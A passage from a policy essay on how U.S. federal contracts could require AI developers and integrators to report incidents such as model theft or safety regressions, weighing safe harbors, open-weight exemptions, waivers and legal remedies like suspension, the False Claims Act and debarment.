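This complaint is fair for cyber incidents, and one shared form would resolve most of it. CIRCIA already allows an exception for companies that must send another agency substantially similar information on a similar schedule, including under a contract, if the two agencies agree to share it. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting the final rule into existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize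 incident reporting* (2026). The complaint is much weaker when an assistant has become less safe, because existing cyber rules don't require companies to report that. The Coalition itself asked GSA to define AI incidents separately from ordinary cyber incidents.

**Contractor liability when a developer won't cooperate.** The integrator can't force the developer to share information, so the Coalition wanted a safe harbor for contractors whose AI provider refuses to cooperate. That would protect the integrator, but it would also mean that neither company faced consequences for the refusal. The developer could decline, the integrator could keep the refusal letter as proof that it had asked, and the agency still wouldn't get the information.

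A better safe harbor would require the integrator to disclose the developer's refusal before the agency awards the contract. The agency could then choose another model, approach the developer directly or accept the risk. An integrator that had disclosed the refusal would not be liable if the developer later concealed a theft.

Developers have their own liability to consider. CIRCIA gives companies that report incidents more protection than the defense rules do, because it keeps their reports out of evidence in lawsuits and limits how regulators can use them. An AI clause couldn't offer the same protection without legislation from Congress.

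Nvidia argued that the June draft would have shut open models out of federal contracts because their publishers could not meet its flowdown requirements. A reporting clause could do the same if it required every developer to sign. The simplest solution is to exempt developers that only publish their weights, and to require the integrator to monitor public reports about the model. Public reports are a poor substitute for the developer's own knowledge. Agencies may reasonably accept them for low-risk work, but should be slower to do so for a system that decides who receives benefits.

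Losing a developer of closed models would harm the government more, especially if no competitor matched its model. An agency could waive the clause in such a case and record why. If the agency granted many waivers, developers would learn that they could refuse it.

A developer that must report what it finds might test its models less. This may be the most serious objection, because a contractor can be sued for hiding a known break-in, but a developer that never ran a test has no results to hide. The clause could require a minimum set of tests on each version that agencies use, and treat a reported failure as compliance rather than a breach of contract. Neither measure would make a developer search for problems that nobody had thought to include in those tests.

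Testing also has commercial value, so developers won't stop testing to avoid some paperwork, but they might stop recording the results that look worst.

### What works against a distant developer

If the developer keeps the theft secret and the agency later learns of it from a newspaper, the government's power to act against the developer depends mostly on which agreements the developer has signed.

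If the developer signed nothing, the agency's fastest response is to stop using the model. GSA's clause allows this at any time, as Will reported. Suspension costs the developer money even without a contract with the agency, and the loss could be substantial if every agency did the same. But caseworkers may depend on the assistant by then, and their managers might decide that continuing to use a model that has been stolen is safer than suddenly doing everything by hand again.

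Terminating the integrator's contract would mostly punish the wrong company. After a termination for cause, GSA's clause can make a contractor pay up to 25 percent of the affected order's value to remove the system, which is up to $1 million on a $4 million order. The integrator could recover that money from the developer only if their agreements provided for it, and standard AI terms probably don't.

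The False Claims Act can reach a company several tiers down, as the Swiss Automation settlement showed. The government would have to connect the developer's conduct to a false claim for payment. If the developer had promised the platform to report thefts, then lied to keep the sales going, the government would have a plausible case. If the developer had promised nothing and nobody had asked, its silence would probably not be enough.

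The agreements in the chain could name the government as an intended beneficiary with the right to enforce the reporting term. The agency could then sue the developer without having a contract with it. Developers and platforms would resist such a term, and the agency would still have to prove its losses from the delay.

Debarment is weaker than it sounds. It normally extends to many subcontracts, but the usual rule exempts those for off-the-shelf products. A developer could argue that its standard model is an off-the-shelf product and keep supplying agencies through the platform.

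A direct agreement would give the government better options. The government could take the developer's models off the accepted list, claim an agreed sum for each late report, or require an outside review of the developer's incident records. The agreed sum would be particularly useful because the government would not have to prove its loss. Officials could also claim it when a report was only five days late and cutting off the model would be disproportionate.
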